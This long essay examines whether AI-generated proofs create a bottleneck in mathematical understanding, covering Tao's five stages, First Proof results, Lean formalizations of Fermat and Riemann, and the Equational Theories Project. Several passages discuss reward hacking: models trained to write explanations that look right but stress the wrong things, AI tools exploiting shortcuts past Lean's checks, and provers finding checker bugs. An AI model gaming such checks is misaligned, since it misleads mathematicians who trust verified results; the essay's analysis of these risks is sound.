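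The best evidence for waiting is how quickly AI learned to check proofs. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began a five-year project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had finished a formal proof, largely by itself, in eleven days. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts this alongside a smaller case. Its author, Hiroki Fukui, is a forensic psychiatrist who sent a number theory journal a sixty-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer advised him to formalize the argument in Lean with AI coding agents, and didn't look for the mistake. Fukui had never written a line of Lean. Months later, at the last step, he had to write down a claim that his argument needed but that he had never proved.

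That reviewer spent very little time, and the author found the gap in his own proof. If every author had to do the same, referees would spend no time on wrong proofs. Someone who favors waiting for better AI could add that nobody has to read most of the correct proofs either. If an AI could explain any proof on request, an unread proof would be no more of a problem than an unread book in a library.

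### From one stage to five

Tao replies that solving a problem involves several jobs, and that AI has sped them up by very different amounts. In his August essay, he identifies five jobs by stating a goal for mathematics, finding what goes wrong with it, and revising it. "Solve as many problems as possible" rewards wrong solutions, and mathematicians already regularly receive supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis by email. Adding "and verify them" still allows correct proofs that nobody understands, not even the people who prompted the AI. He keeps adding conditions until he has the following sequence.

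| Stage | What has to happen | What Tao expects of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Somebody or something finds a proof | Already much faster in many cases |
| Verification | A person or program confirms every step | Already much faster in many cases |
| Exposition | Somebody writes it so that others can follow | A mixed record that should improve |
| Acceptance | Other mathematicians digest the result and use it | Useful filters, but no replacement for referees |
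| Canonicalization | The result enters textbooks in its natural form | Less help than at any other stage |

The last stage is the slowest, and Tao considers it the most valuable. During this stage, a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and becomes something that students learn and engineers can use. AI companies depend on this stage too, since they train their models on the mathematical textbooks and theories it has produced.

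In March, Tao placed the bottleneck at a stage nearer the top of the August list. He said at UCLA that First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, had shown "a definite verification bottleneck". People had used AI to produce many proofs for its first ten problems, some good and some terrible, and sorting them was slow. OpenAI had tried those problems with an internal model, and its account, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. By 2 May, at Stanford, Tao was saying that generation and verification were both becoming automated, while digestion, his name for understanding a proof and making it usable by others, "has not budged". Digestion covers most of the last three stages in the August list.

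Speeding up one stage of a process moves the backlog to the next, so Tao can reasonably name a new bottleneck when AI gets through the old one. A sceptic might still accuse him of shifting his argument, and might expect AI to overcome the digestion bottleneck as it did verification. But Tao had already complained in March that nobody had an effective way to judge how novel or interesting the AI proofs were.

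### A queue with invented numbers

To see what a filter for correctness can do, suppose the experts in some field can spare 100 hours a month for other people's proofs. They need 2 hours to check whether a proof is right, and another 8 to digest it if it is. Before AI, 10 proofs arrive each month and 8 are right. Checking takes 20 hours and digesting takes 64, for a total of 84, so no queue forms.

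AI then raises the number of proofs to 40 a month, of which 20 are right. Clearing all 40 would take 80 + 160 = 240 hours. The filter in the third row requires every proof to come with a Lean certificate, which removes the wrong proofs and the 2-hour check.

| Situation | Proofs arriving per month | Right proofs digested | Change in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 8 | None |
| AI, no filter | 40 | About 8 | Grows by about 23 |
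| AI with a Lean filter | 20 | 12 or 13 | Grows by 7 or 8 |
| Filter, and AI proves twice as much | 40 | 12 or 13 | Grows by 27 or 28 |
| Filter, and AI halves digestion time | 20 | 20 | Shrinks by 5 |
| Filter, and AI does both | 40 | 25 | Grows by 15 |

The filter is well worth having, because it lets experts digest 50% more proofs. But the queue still grows, and once AI proves twice as much, it grows faster than it did without the filter. The queue grows if the number of correct proofs, multiplied by the hours each takes to digest, exceeds the hours experts have available.

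Better AI raises the first number and may lower the second. Tao and the optimists disagree about which will change faster, and the comparison with cars can't settle that.

### The Erdős backlog and the October flood

The real queue that Tao watches is on a wiki page that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems, where about 20 solutions were awaiting assessment in May. In a typical comment, the poster said that a draft had passed several AI checks, that there was no time to verify every detail, and that help would be welcome. Volunteers used to spend an hour on each of these. In August Tao wrote that problem sites such as this one contained "dozens" of AI-generated submissions, and that no expert had come forward to vouch for a substantial number of them. Some submitters had said they weren't qualified to do so either. But "dozens" includes submissions that were no longer waiting, so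 it doesn't show whether the queue grew over the summer.

Twenty proofs is a small backlog, and the interesting ones don't necessarily stay in it for long. Liam Price's solution to problem 1196 proved Mertens's theorem without naming it. Nature says its strategy surprised specialists, and cites a preprint by Alexeev and colleagues that followed within weeks. Experts seem to respond quickly when a proof contains a new idea. The remaining proofs may be unchecked partly because nobody expects to learn much from them, which would make the backlog less worrying than its size suggests, but somebody still has to look at a proof to find out whether it contains a new idea.

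AI can now also send proofs that have already been checked. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, reports an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems in Lean for a few hundred dollars per problem. Success was also rare in a later test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, for which Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August for their interest and difficulty and gave five AI models $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3 percent), and the other four models solved none.

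A company can produce many results despite a low success rate if it tries enough problems. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results after posing about 4,000 open problems to a model, which used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42 percent of the results, which leaves more than 200 without one. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, a rate that Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for mathematics at the frontier. Output on this scale is what Tao means by proof abundance.

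Mathematicians began digesting some of the solutions almost at once. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a note from Roman Sauer, who recognised a favourite trick of his in two of the solutions within days of the release. The trick replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from another branch of mathematics, and the two solutions were to problems that he thought could not be further apart. He recognised it because he had used the construction several times in his own work. A reader who had not would have had to find the idea in the text.

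### What First Proof measured

The most careful evidence on how AI performs at the different stages comes from First Proof's later rounds. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in at most eight pages and never made public. At the end of May they gave four systems 24 hours each to work on the problems without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were programs built by university teams that call commercial models many times. Tao and Sahai were among the leaders of the UCLA team. Thirty experts then graded the 39 solutions, with two or three referees for each, without knowing which system had produced them.

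For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution passed, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Two others had attempts that a mathematician might fix with a lot of work. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry.

A badly written solution could still pass, because the organizers told referees to rate any correct and comprehensible solution "minor revisions" or better, however bad its exposition or citations. Both were often bad. The solutions tended to explain routine steps at length and the hardest ones too briefly, sometimes with only an appeal to "standard arguments". Two solutions to a geometry problem set by Richard Schwartz borrowed heavily from a recent paper of his, including the letters he used as labels, but never cited it. None of the solutions to that problem contained a diagram, although specialists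 need diagrams to follow such constructions. There were exceptions, such as ChatGPT's solution to a problem in computability theory, whose exposition referees rated as perhaps slightly above that of a typical human solution.

Four months later the systems had improved, though unevenly. The third batch used new problems and allowed proofs of up to 12 pages, so its results are only roughly comparable with June's. First Proof (2026) announced that the program ProofCouncil had answered nine problems correctly and GPT-6 Astra seven, each two more than in June. Each problem was solved by at least one system. Referees again did not know which system they were grading, but this time they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1 (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for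 AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026), so a wrong answer scored lower than no answer. Anthropic's system Siege submitted nothing for five problems. A model that submits nothing when it has no proof would greatly help with a real backlog.

Citations improved substantially. The referees found them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of those from ProofCouncil, which is built mainly on Astra. Poor citation therefore looks like a fault that engineering can fix. Exposition is further behind, and even among ProofCouncil's answers, about a third got a negative average score for it.

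GPT-6 Astra produced its ten solutions for $36, while grading took roughly a day and a half of expert time per solution, with about thirty experts meeting for two days in each round. The experts read each solution two or three times and wrote reports, which is more than most journals would manage, but none of them had to learn a proof well enough to teach it.

### A certified proof of the wrong statement

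Formal checking would have spared those referees a lot of work. It can't tell them whether the program has checked the right statement. Klowden and Tao use Fermat's Last Theorem as their example. For any whole number n greater than 2, it rules out natural numbers a, b and c with

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

Readers understand that the natural numbers in Fermat's Last Theorem start at 1. An AI that lets them start at 0 can prove the theorem false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A proof assistant would correctly certify this proof as valid, even though the statement it disproves is not the one mathematicians meant.

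Experts have come close to the same mistake. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The function has no value at 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, produced one that nobody had chosen. Fukui reports that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if this accidental value had been zero, the library's version of the hypothesis would have been trivially false. Two other mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point 1.

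Many people had examined that statement because the problem is famous, but most results get less attention. When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's October release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In their survey *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), including Tao and Sahai, describe a trained model that scores how well a formal statement matches its source. They think it may reduce the work of review, though its score doesn't prove that the two mean the same. Since a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, checking the match seems to add only modest work per result, and seems the weakest of the reasons to expect a lasting queue.

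Whether a result is new, important or useful is a separate matter. Fukui says editors ask referees to judge five things: correctness, whether the paper proves what it claims, significance, clarity and, indirectly, who deserves credit. He says a proof assistant checks the first and part of the second.

### Whether anyone can train an AI to explain

AI companies improved their provers partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Lean provides a score that is hard to fake. When someone at Stanford asked whether the same method, with people giving the scores, could teach a model to digest proofs, Tao said, "My short answer is no."

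His main reason is reward hacking, which happens when a model learns to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Developers could reward a model for citing the right papers and highlighting the key step, or have other AIs criticize its text. Tao expects a model trained heavily on such rewards to produce papers that look like explanations but stress the wrong things. These would be worse than obviously bad papers, because readers would trust them. His other reason echoes what he told Patel, that people can often tell which ideas were important only after time has passed.

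The objection about time is hard to answer, but it applies mostly to deciding what belongs in the textbooks. Explaining a given proof clearly is a smaller task, and the prospects for that look better than Tao's short answer suggests. Human referees judged ProofCouncil's citations better than Astra's, and ProofCouncil couldn't have been trained in advance to please them. Developers could also test whether a person who has studied an explanation can solve a related problem, instead of scoring the text. OpenAI said in March that it had just released tools for measuring whether people learn when they use its models. A model might still coach readers for the test, but that is harder than satisfying a checklist.

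In August Tao added the opposite worry, that AI might write too well. When people write up a proof, they leave traces of their difficulties, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. AI could remove these traces and leave a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". Tao's example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and later he sought them out.

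First Proof's referees mostly had the opposite complaint, that the solutions were pedantic, oddly organized and sometimes hard to follow. They did see hard steps presented as if they were standard, which Tao fears. But an AI could presumably mark the hard steps if asked, and describe its failed attempts if the company that owns it allowed that. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its October results. Tao's memory of learning through the frustration of reading Bourgain isn't much of a guide to how other people learn, because he is a Fields medalist and plenty of other readers probably gave up.

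### The Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann hypothesis

Two famous results of 2026, both found by the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Anthropic's models, show how long it can take to understand a result after it is found.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends the point (x, y) to (x, y + x²). Another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²), undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, some polynomial map undoes the original. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions on 19 July and said he had discovered it with Claude Fable 5.

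By the end of the month, at most twelve days after the result, Tao had published an account of it called *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. He noted that the example was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. This was an easy case, though, because a counterexample is a single object, and anyone with algebra software can calculate the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place. Only 21 percent of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples. Most of the rest were general proofs, which take longer to absorb.

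The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was very far from that. According to Fukui, Alpöge released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean on 20 November, which he had written with Claude. The note didn't contain the proof, because he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it and thought it wrong to post an enormous unreadable document. Volunteers rebuilt the files on their own machines. The next day, two organizations behind Lean and its library certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

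By 25 November somebody had rewritten the proof in 112,827 lines, about 150 times fewer than the original. A 265-page guide for human readers also appeared, but it reduces the central inequality to thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove. AI agents wrote a part-by-part commentary on the shorter version. The mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed an open collaboration with a readable proof as one of its goals. When Fukui wrote at the end of the month, nobody had produced a complete account that people could follow.

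In August Tao had warned that a verified proof of a major result might soon exist which no human understood well enough to explain. Such a proof appeared three months later. Fukui calls the missing explanation an "understanding debt" and argues that mathematicians need to supply it because they can't apply a method to the next problem until someone understands why it works.

Yet in mathematics, a few weeks is not a long time to go without understanding a proof. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians needed years to write it out in full. Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, but a referee's questions exposed a gap, and the repaired version appeared in May 1995. If people can explain the Riemann proof within a year, AI will have helped them understand it faster, at least for a theorem that so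 many mathematicians want to understand.

Most of the 372 October results will never attract that kind of attention. At Stanford, Tao illustrated the problem with Szemerédi's theorem, a hard result from the 1970s whose first proof was complicated and opaque. Later mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers, found more illuminating proofs. Tao asked what would happen to the rest if AI produced ten or a hundred comparable results and there were still only one Gowers to digest them. He readily agreed that knowing a theorem is true can help somebody find a better proof. But somebody has to want to look for one, and a second proof earns less credit than the first.

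### A measurement that could settle it

The evidence so far favours the optimists on checking and Tao on digestion, but nobody has yet measured digestion directly. To do so, researchers could ask specialists to digest a random sample of correct AI results, perhaps from the October release. Half of the specialists would have the best AI help available, and the other half would have none. The sample has to be random because famous results attract volunteers and would make digestion look easy.

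The researchers would record how many hours each specialist needed to pass two tests. The first, which Tao proposed, is to give a talk on the proof and answer questions from other experts. The second is to use the proof's method on a related problem, which is harder to bluff. They would repeat the measurements with each new generation of models and compare the hours with the number of correct proofs arriving. If the number of proofs triples in a year and the hours per proof fall by half, the total work rises by 50 percent, and the queue will grow unless there are more experts. If the hours per proof fall by 90 percent instead, the total work drops to 30 percent of what it was, and Tao's case for rebuilding the institutions becomes much weaker.

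AI referees need a separate test. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes one built from First Proof's second batch, in which a model must decide which solutions are sound. Discarding the weakest system and narrowing the set left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. A model that rejected everything would be right 81 percent of the time, so a convincing test would need many more proofs and a better balance of flawed and correct ones. It would also have to measure whether the model can tell which correct proofs a specialist would want to read.

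A good rule for all such tests, taken from Adamczewski and Bloom's study of Erdős problems, is to set the list in advance and report every failure. Meanwhile, the Erdős site could provide an easier measure than any of these by publishing when each AI-assisted solution arrived and when somebody vouched for it.

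## Building projects and libraries designed for machines

If experts can digest only a limited number of proofs, one answer is to give AI work that doesn't require anyone to digest each proof. Such projects are the main thing Tao wants mathematicians to build. He told the Stanford audience that traditional mathematics can perhaps absorb only so much help from AI, and that people should experiment with kinds of mathematics that weren't possible before and can grow with the machines. These new kinds of mathematics correspond to the freeways in his comparison.

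At a panel in November 2014, long before chatbots, Tao predicted projects with hundreds of participants, with computers instead of referees checking the results, according to Quanta Magazine. Other sciences have since moved a long way toward large teams, with papers by 10 or 50 authors becoming much more common, but mathematicians have stayed at one or two co-authors for decades.

### Polymath 8 as the human model

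In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 70 million of each other. Mathematicians believe the true figure is 2. Zhang's argument happened to give 70 million, and other people began to lower that number, at first separately and then together in Polymath 8, one of about 15 open collaborations that mathematicians ran on blogs and wikis. After about a year they had lowered it to 246.

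Tao thinks this worked because the project had an obvious goal and a number that measured progress toward it. The work also split into pieces, so people could help without understanding all of it. Partial progress counted, since a method that reached 3 million was worth having even if it couldn't reach 2 million. And there were far more things to try than two or three people could handle.

Tao acknowledges that Polymath projects rarely produced deep new ideas, though they were good at breadth because someone in the crowd usually recognised a lemma from another field. Polymath 8 is an example. James Maynard, working alone, found a new method that lowered the bound to 600, and the group then refined his method to reach 246.

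The projects eventually petered out because people did all the checking by hand. Somebody had to read hundreds of comments, tactfully correct the wrong ones and fit the rest together, which was practically a full-time job. A project for machines therefore also needs answers that a computer can check.

Lean does this, and it also makes the work easier to split. In a November post, Tao (2023) described how this works when Lean is combined with a blueprint, a plan in ordinary language that breaks a proof into small linked statements. Contributors can prove a single statement without following the whole argument, and someone who understands the argument can revise the plan without knowing Lean.

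### Twenty-two million questions about algebra

Tao then chose a very basic topic to fit these conditions. The Equational Theories Project, which he launched in September 2024, concerns operations, such as addition, that combine any two elements of a set into a third. An operation, written ◇ here, may obey laws such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) lists 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For each ordered pair of different laws, participants set out to determine whether every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

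Some of the implications are trivial. For example, if x = x ◇ y for every x and y, then x = x ◇ x, because y can be x. Tao estimated that a graduate student could settle most of the others in about an hour each, but there were 22 million implications in total, too many to assign to graduate students.

The participants first shortened the list. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so nobody has to prove that separately. Every law also has a mirror image, with the two sides of each product swapped, and an answer about two laws also holds for their mirror images. With such shortcuts, 10,657 direct proofs established all of the roughly 8.2 million true implications.

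A single operation that satisfies the first law but not the second is enough to refute a false implication. A computer checked all of the about 4.3 billion operations on sets of two, three or four elements in 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of them refuted 96.3 percent of the false implications.

Automated theorem provers, which are much older than language models, could handle the true ones. These programs apply logical rules mechanically until they reach the target. With default settings, a prover called Prover9 can derive all the listed consequences of almost any law in the set in at most a second.

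The following question was beyond the search of small sets. Does the law

x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y)

imply that x = x ◇ x? It does not. Take the numbers from 0 to 10, with arithmetic that starts again from 0 at 11, much as a clock does at 12, and define x ◇ y as x + 7y. Working outward from the innermost bracket gives:

- x ◇ y = x + 7y
- (x ◇ y) ◇ x = 8x + 7y
- ((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y = 8x + 14y = 8x + 3y
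- y ◇ (8x + 3y) = y + 56x + 21y = 56x + 22y = x

The last step works because 56 is 5 × 11 + 1 and 22 is 2 × 11. So the first law holds for every x and y. But x ◇ x = 8x, which is 8 when x is 1, so the second law fails.

The search stopped at operations on four elements, but apart from the trivial case of a single element, no operation on fewer than seven elements obeys the first law. Extending the search to five would have meant checking about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Somebody had to think of trying only operations of the form ax + by, and a computer could then scan for values of a and b that worked.

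People invented many such tricks for the remaining questions. Perhaps two dozen refutations each needed their own delicate construction, and the hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

More than fifty people took part, including some with no graduate training in mathematics. With Lean, they could work together without having to trust one another's algebra. A script on GitHub, a code-sharing site, assigned each task to one person at a time and tested the result. The organizers banned shortcuts that bypass Lean's full check, partly because they expected AI tools to exploit them. Lean checked the direct proofs and about 587,000 refutations, and ordinary programs outside Lean extended these results to the millions of other cases.

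Language models did little of this work. Participants had hoped the models would write many of the proofs, but the older provers were much better at it, and the models mostly helped program the project's charts and websites. By May 2026, Tao said, leading models could answer 99.9 percent of the questions with Lean proofs but needed about 30 minutes for each. At that rate, all 22 million questions would take more than 1,200 years of model time. Tao advises starting with the cheapest tools and saving both experts and expensive AI for what is left.

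### The spoken figures and the paper

Some of the numbers Tao gave at Stanford differ from those in the project's paper.

| | In the talk | In the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | About 4,000 | 4,694 |
| Questions | 22 million | 22,028,942 |
| Time to settle them | Three months | About seven months, to 14 April 2025 |
| Done automatically | About 95 percent, by theorem provers | 96.3 percent of the false ones by trying small sets; provers can do all the true ones |
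| Very hard cases | About 100 | Perhaps two dozen |

His point still holds after all of these corrections. The figure of three months is the clearest error, though it is too long for almost all of the answers. By 16 October 2024 only 362 were still unknown, less than 0.002 percent of the total, and settling those took the other six months.

The project avoided congestion very well. It turned 22 million results into one paper, and no referee has to read the proofs of the individual implications. It also needed a lot of management. Bolan and colleagues compare the organizers to the lead scientist and senior postdocs of a large experiment, and say the project should have had more organizers from the start.

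The mathematical value is harder to judge. Participants discovered some new algebraic structures, including a family whose finite members always seem to have n² or 2n² elements, though nobody has proved this. But Tao says that problems suited to this kind of work may not be as deep as those professionals usually choose. This kind of work favors questions that people can write down in advance and in large numbers, which excludes most of what Avigad admires in Riemann.

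### A cheat sheet for weak models

The project produced 22 million answers but no short account of what makes an implication true. There does seem to be a pattern, since a small neural network trained on only 0.1 percent of the answers predicted the others with 92.2 percent accuracy, though it could not produce reasons for its predictions.

In March 2026 Tao and Damek Davis launched a contest to extract that pattern in a form people can read. *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a 2026 post on Tao's blog What's new, gives the rules. Contestants write a cheat sheet, which a cheap open-source model uses to answer true-or-false questions. Tao describes the cheat sheet as one page, but the limit is 10 kilobytes, which is closer to three.

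Without help, the cheap models were right about half the time, and simple prompts raised this to between 55 and 60 percent. By 2 May, according to Tao, the best cheat sheets were reaching 80 to 90 percent. Part of that gain may be easy to get, because about 63 percent of all the implications are false. Unless the organizers balanced the test questions, a model that always answered "false" would score about 63 percent, though a score above 80 percent requires some algebra.

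A second stage was under way by May. Contestants supply a program that can call open models on a limited budget. The host's rules, SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, require each answer to come with either a Lean proof or a finite counterexample, which another program checks, so guessing is no use. Tao sees no reason to restrict AI in a contest like this. He hopes the winning entries will capture the most productive techniques for such problems, which would let people learn something from the 22 million answers after all.

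### Rough proofs and finished libraries

Mathematicians could also build libraries for machines. AI would quickly fill a library with rough proofs that Lean accepts, and people would improve the ones that matter. Lean suits this because a later theorem relies only on the statement of an earlier one, so people can replace an ugly proof with a good one without breaking the theorems that depend on it.

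A bad definition is much harder to replace, because every statement that uses it has to change. The Equational Theories Project had this problem, though AI didn't cause it. Its members wrote their own theory of a basic structure, the free magma, before noticing that Mathlib already had the concept. By then they didn't think switching was worth the effort.

Tao distinguishes two kinds of formalization, which he calls "merely true" and multi-objective. In the first, people only want to know that a theorem is true, so the code can be ugly. In the second, they also want to read the code, reuse it and connect it with other work. At Stanford he said that current AI was suitable for the first kind, but that for the second, people had to plan the work and give AI only small, well-defined parts.

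His example of the first kind is explicit analytic number theory, where specialists work out the exact constants in known results. Improving one constant should improve many others, like changing a cell in a spreadsheet, but recalculating them by hand is tedious work that hardly anyone would miss.

The second kind was going badly in May. An AI agent given a whole paper tended to divide it differently from the people already working on the project, and to prove the same fact repeatedly instead of stating it once in general form. When it got stuck, it didn't ask on the forum those people used. Developers had trained such systems mainly to produce code that Lean accepts. Jiang and colleagues similarly treat proving a theorem and getting code accepted into a shared library as different achievements, rather than different levels of the same one.

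### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

A far larger example appeared four months after Tao's talk. Tianyi Peng works at Anthropic and has a group at Columbia University that builds tools for AI formalization. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), he wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on the theorem and did not expect it to finish.

The first attempts failed. Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel and soon lost track of the project. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from a Columbia lab, says they also duplicated one another's work. The team then moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had built with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. It keeps a single map of all the statements in a project and their dependencies, so that agents can see what needs proving next. Each statement has a plain-language description, which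 helps agents find existing results. People can also take on tasks. The platform deals with several of the problems Tao had described in May.

| Measure | Size of the finished proof |
|---|---|
| Theorems | 29,511 |
| Smaller supporting lemmas | About 533,000 |
| Lines of Lean | About 13 million, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate |
| Compared with Mathlib | More than five times as many lines, and nearly 20 times as long to compile |
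| Text the model produced | About six billion tokens (words or parts of words) |

AI did nearly all of the translation. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a technical companion to the announcement, says that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and otherwise gave encouragement or commented on priorities. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before others worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. But the mathematics came from people. Claude followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's published account of Andrew Wiles's argument, and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects, including Kevin Buzzard's.

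How usable the result is depends on the user. Buzzard told Anthropic that such output is now "robust enough to be built upon", since the later layers of this proof rest on earlier ones. But according to the technical companion, the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. The code also proves deep theorems such as Ribet's only in the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, so a number theorist who wants Ribet's theorem in general won't find it there.

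In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard describes checking the proof himself. Moving between files could be sluggish even on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He says the work tells mathematicians essentially nothing new about Fermat's Last Theorem, which he was already 99.9 percent sure of. He is excited by the prospect of AI doing the same for recent papers, some of which rely on results that are only "known to the experts".

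When no person reads a proof, trust in it depends on the checker. Within days of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the security company Trail of Bits showed a tiny false proof of the same theorem that Lean had accepted because of a bug. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), and Lean's developers have since patched it. Two independent checkers had also accepted Claude's proof, so it did not depend on Lean alone. Any library that takes in millions of lines from AI should require the same independent checks, because a system trained to get proofs accepted may well find such bugs before people do.

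Such projects don't always need a company's resources. Anthropic's researchers also formalized Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days using three ordinary Claude subscriptions.

### Who cleans up afterwards

The main objection to rough libraries is Tao's point that whoever writes the messy proof gets the credit for being first, which leaves others less incentive to write a better version. He adds that people who do write one may copy chunks of the messy code instead of polishing it. His example was imaginary, but the Fermat proof has since become a real one.

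Buzzard is carrying on. He has £1 million from the EPSRC, a British funding agency, and had promised to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s. Claude went well beyond that, but Buzzard had also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a document in which people can explore a modern proof. On Xena he guesses that Anthropic is unlikely to do this work, because it will feel that its job is done.

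This is encouraging but a weak test, since Tao was worried about volunteers, and someone with a grant and a list of promises is especially unlikely to quit. Comparing how many people contributed to Buzzard's project in the months before and after September would be a better test. The case does suggest one remedy, paying for the readable version as a separate piece of work. Another would be to change how mathematicians assign credit.

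Polymath 8 is better evidence against the objection. Zhang already had the credit for proving that a bound exists, and a crowd of mathematicians still spent a year improving it, because they had a number to lower. Rough formal proofs also have numbers to lower, such as their length and compile time. The quick shortening of the Riemann proof fits this. AI can help shorten proofs too. Jiang and colleagues mention an early language model, GPT-f, whose 23 shorter proofs of known theorems were added to the main library of Metamath, an older proof checker. The risk is that people will improve only what they measure, and the shortest proof of a theorem is often a poor one to learn from.

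The later proofs of Szemerédi's theorem are weak evidence against the objection, because they offered more than clarity. The theorem says that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers also contains evenly spaced sequences of any length. Mathematicians celebrated the later proofs even though the result was no longer in doubt. Hillel Furstenberg's, from 1977, linked the problem to dynamical systems, and Gowers's gave much better estimates of how large the set has to be. Mathematicians have long rewarded new ideas about old theorems much more than they have rewarded cleaning up. Someone who tidied Claude's Fermat proof would have neither a new method nor a stronger theorem to show for it.

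The strongest support for Tao's worry comes from his own project. Participants developed a sophisticated theory of one law to settle questions about it, and finite counterexamples later settled the same questions without the theory. Bolan and colleagues admit that nobody would have found the theory if the counterexamples had come first. They also suspect that they missed some more interesting human proofs by using theorem provers so early.

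Tao has since made a stronger version of this argument. He says mathematicians usually pose a problem because working on it develops the field, not because they badly need the answer. In a passage Baker quotes, he warns that solving such a problem too early with AI alone, particularly without showing how it was solved, can become "a net negative for the progress of mathematics as a whole".

Fermat's Last Theorem was fairly safe from this, because people had been studying and explaining Wiles's proof for thirty years before Claude translated it. Most of the published literature is also fairly safe, as are tables of constants that nobody wants to calculate, so these are sensible places for machines to start. A better library does not protect open problems that people are still learning from.

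## Keeping parts of mathematics for people

Open problems may need a different kind of protection, more like closing a street to cars. People who argue for this usually start with William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982. In a 1994 essay, which Tao quoted at Stanford, Thurston wrote that mathematicians are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions and proofs", and that they succeed if their work "enables people to think and understand more clearly and effectively about mathematics".

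Thurston was replying to critics who had used one of his own theorems to warn that a great insight with an incomplete proof could become a roadblock for everyone else. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) return to that dispute and conclude that a real solution has to be both correct and intelligible. Before AI, the two usually went together, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without grasping some of the ideas behind it.

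Few mathematicians openly disagree with Thurston. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI, an advisory group of nine leading mathematicians, calls human understanding "of paramount importance". But valuing understanding doesn't justify keeping AI out of any part of mathematics, since an AI that explains a proof well also helps people understand. András Juhász of Oxford wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) he objects to keeping problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. Anyone who wants AI-free areas has to show that people end up understanding less when AI solves the problems.

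### Cohn on answers without understanding

Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, argues something close to this in a guest post on Tao's blog, *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). Technical debt is a programmers' term for the extra work that quick, messy code creates later. Cohn's argument has four premises:

- People who lack understanding can't work out which question they need answered, so answers alone are of limited use to them.
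- Nobody acquires deep understanding passively, even from an excellent teacher.
- A discovery adds little to human knowledge until other people have worked through it.
- Current AI is much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and often produces "math slop" that is unpleasant to read.

His example for the third is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Cohn says that even if the proof is valid, it hasn't had the impact one would hope for because other mathematicians haven't been able to fully understand it.

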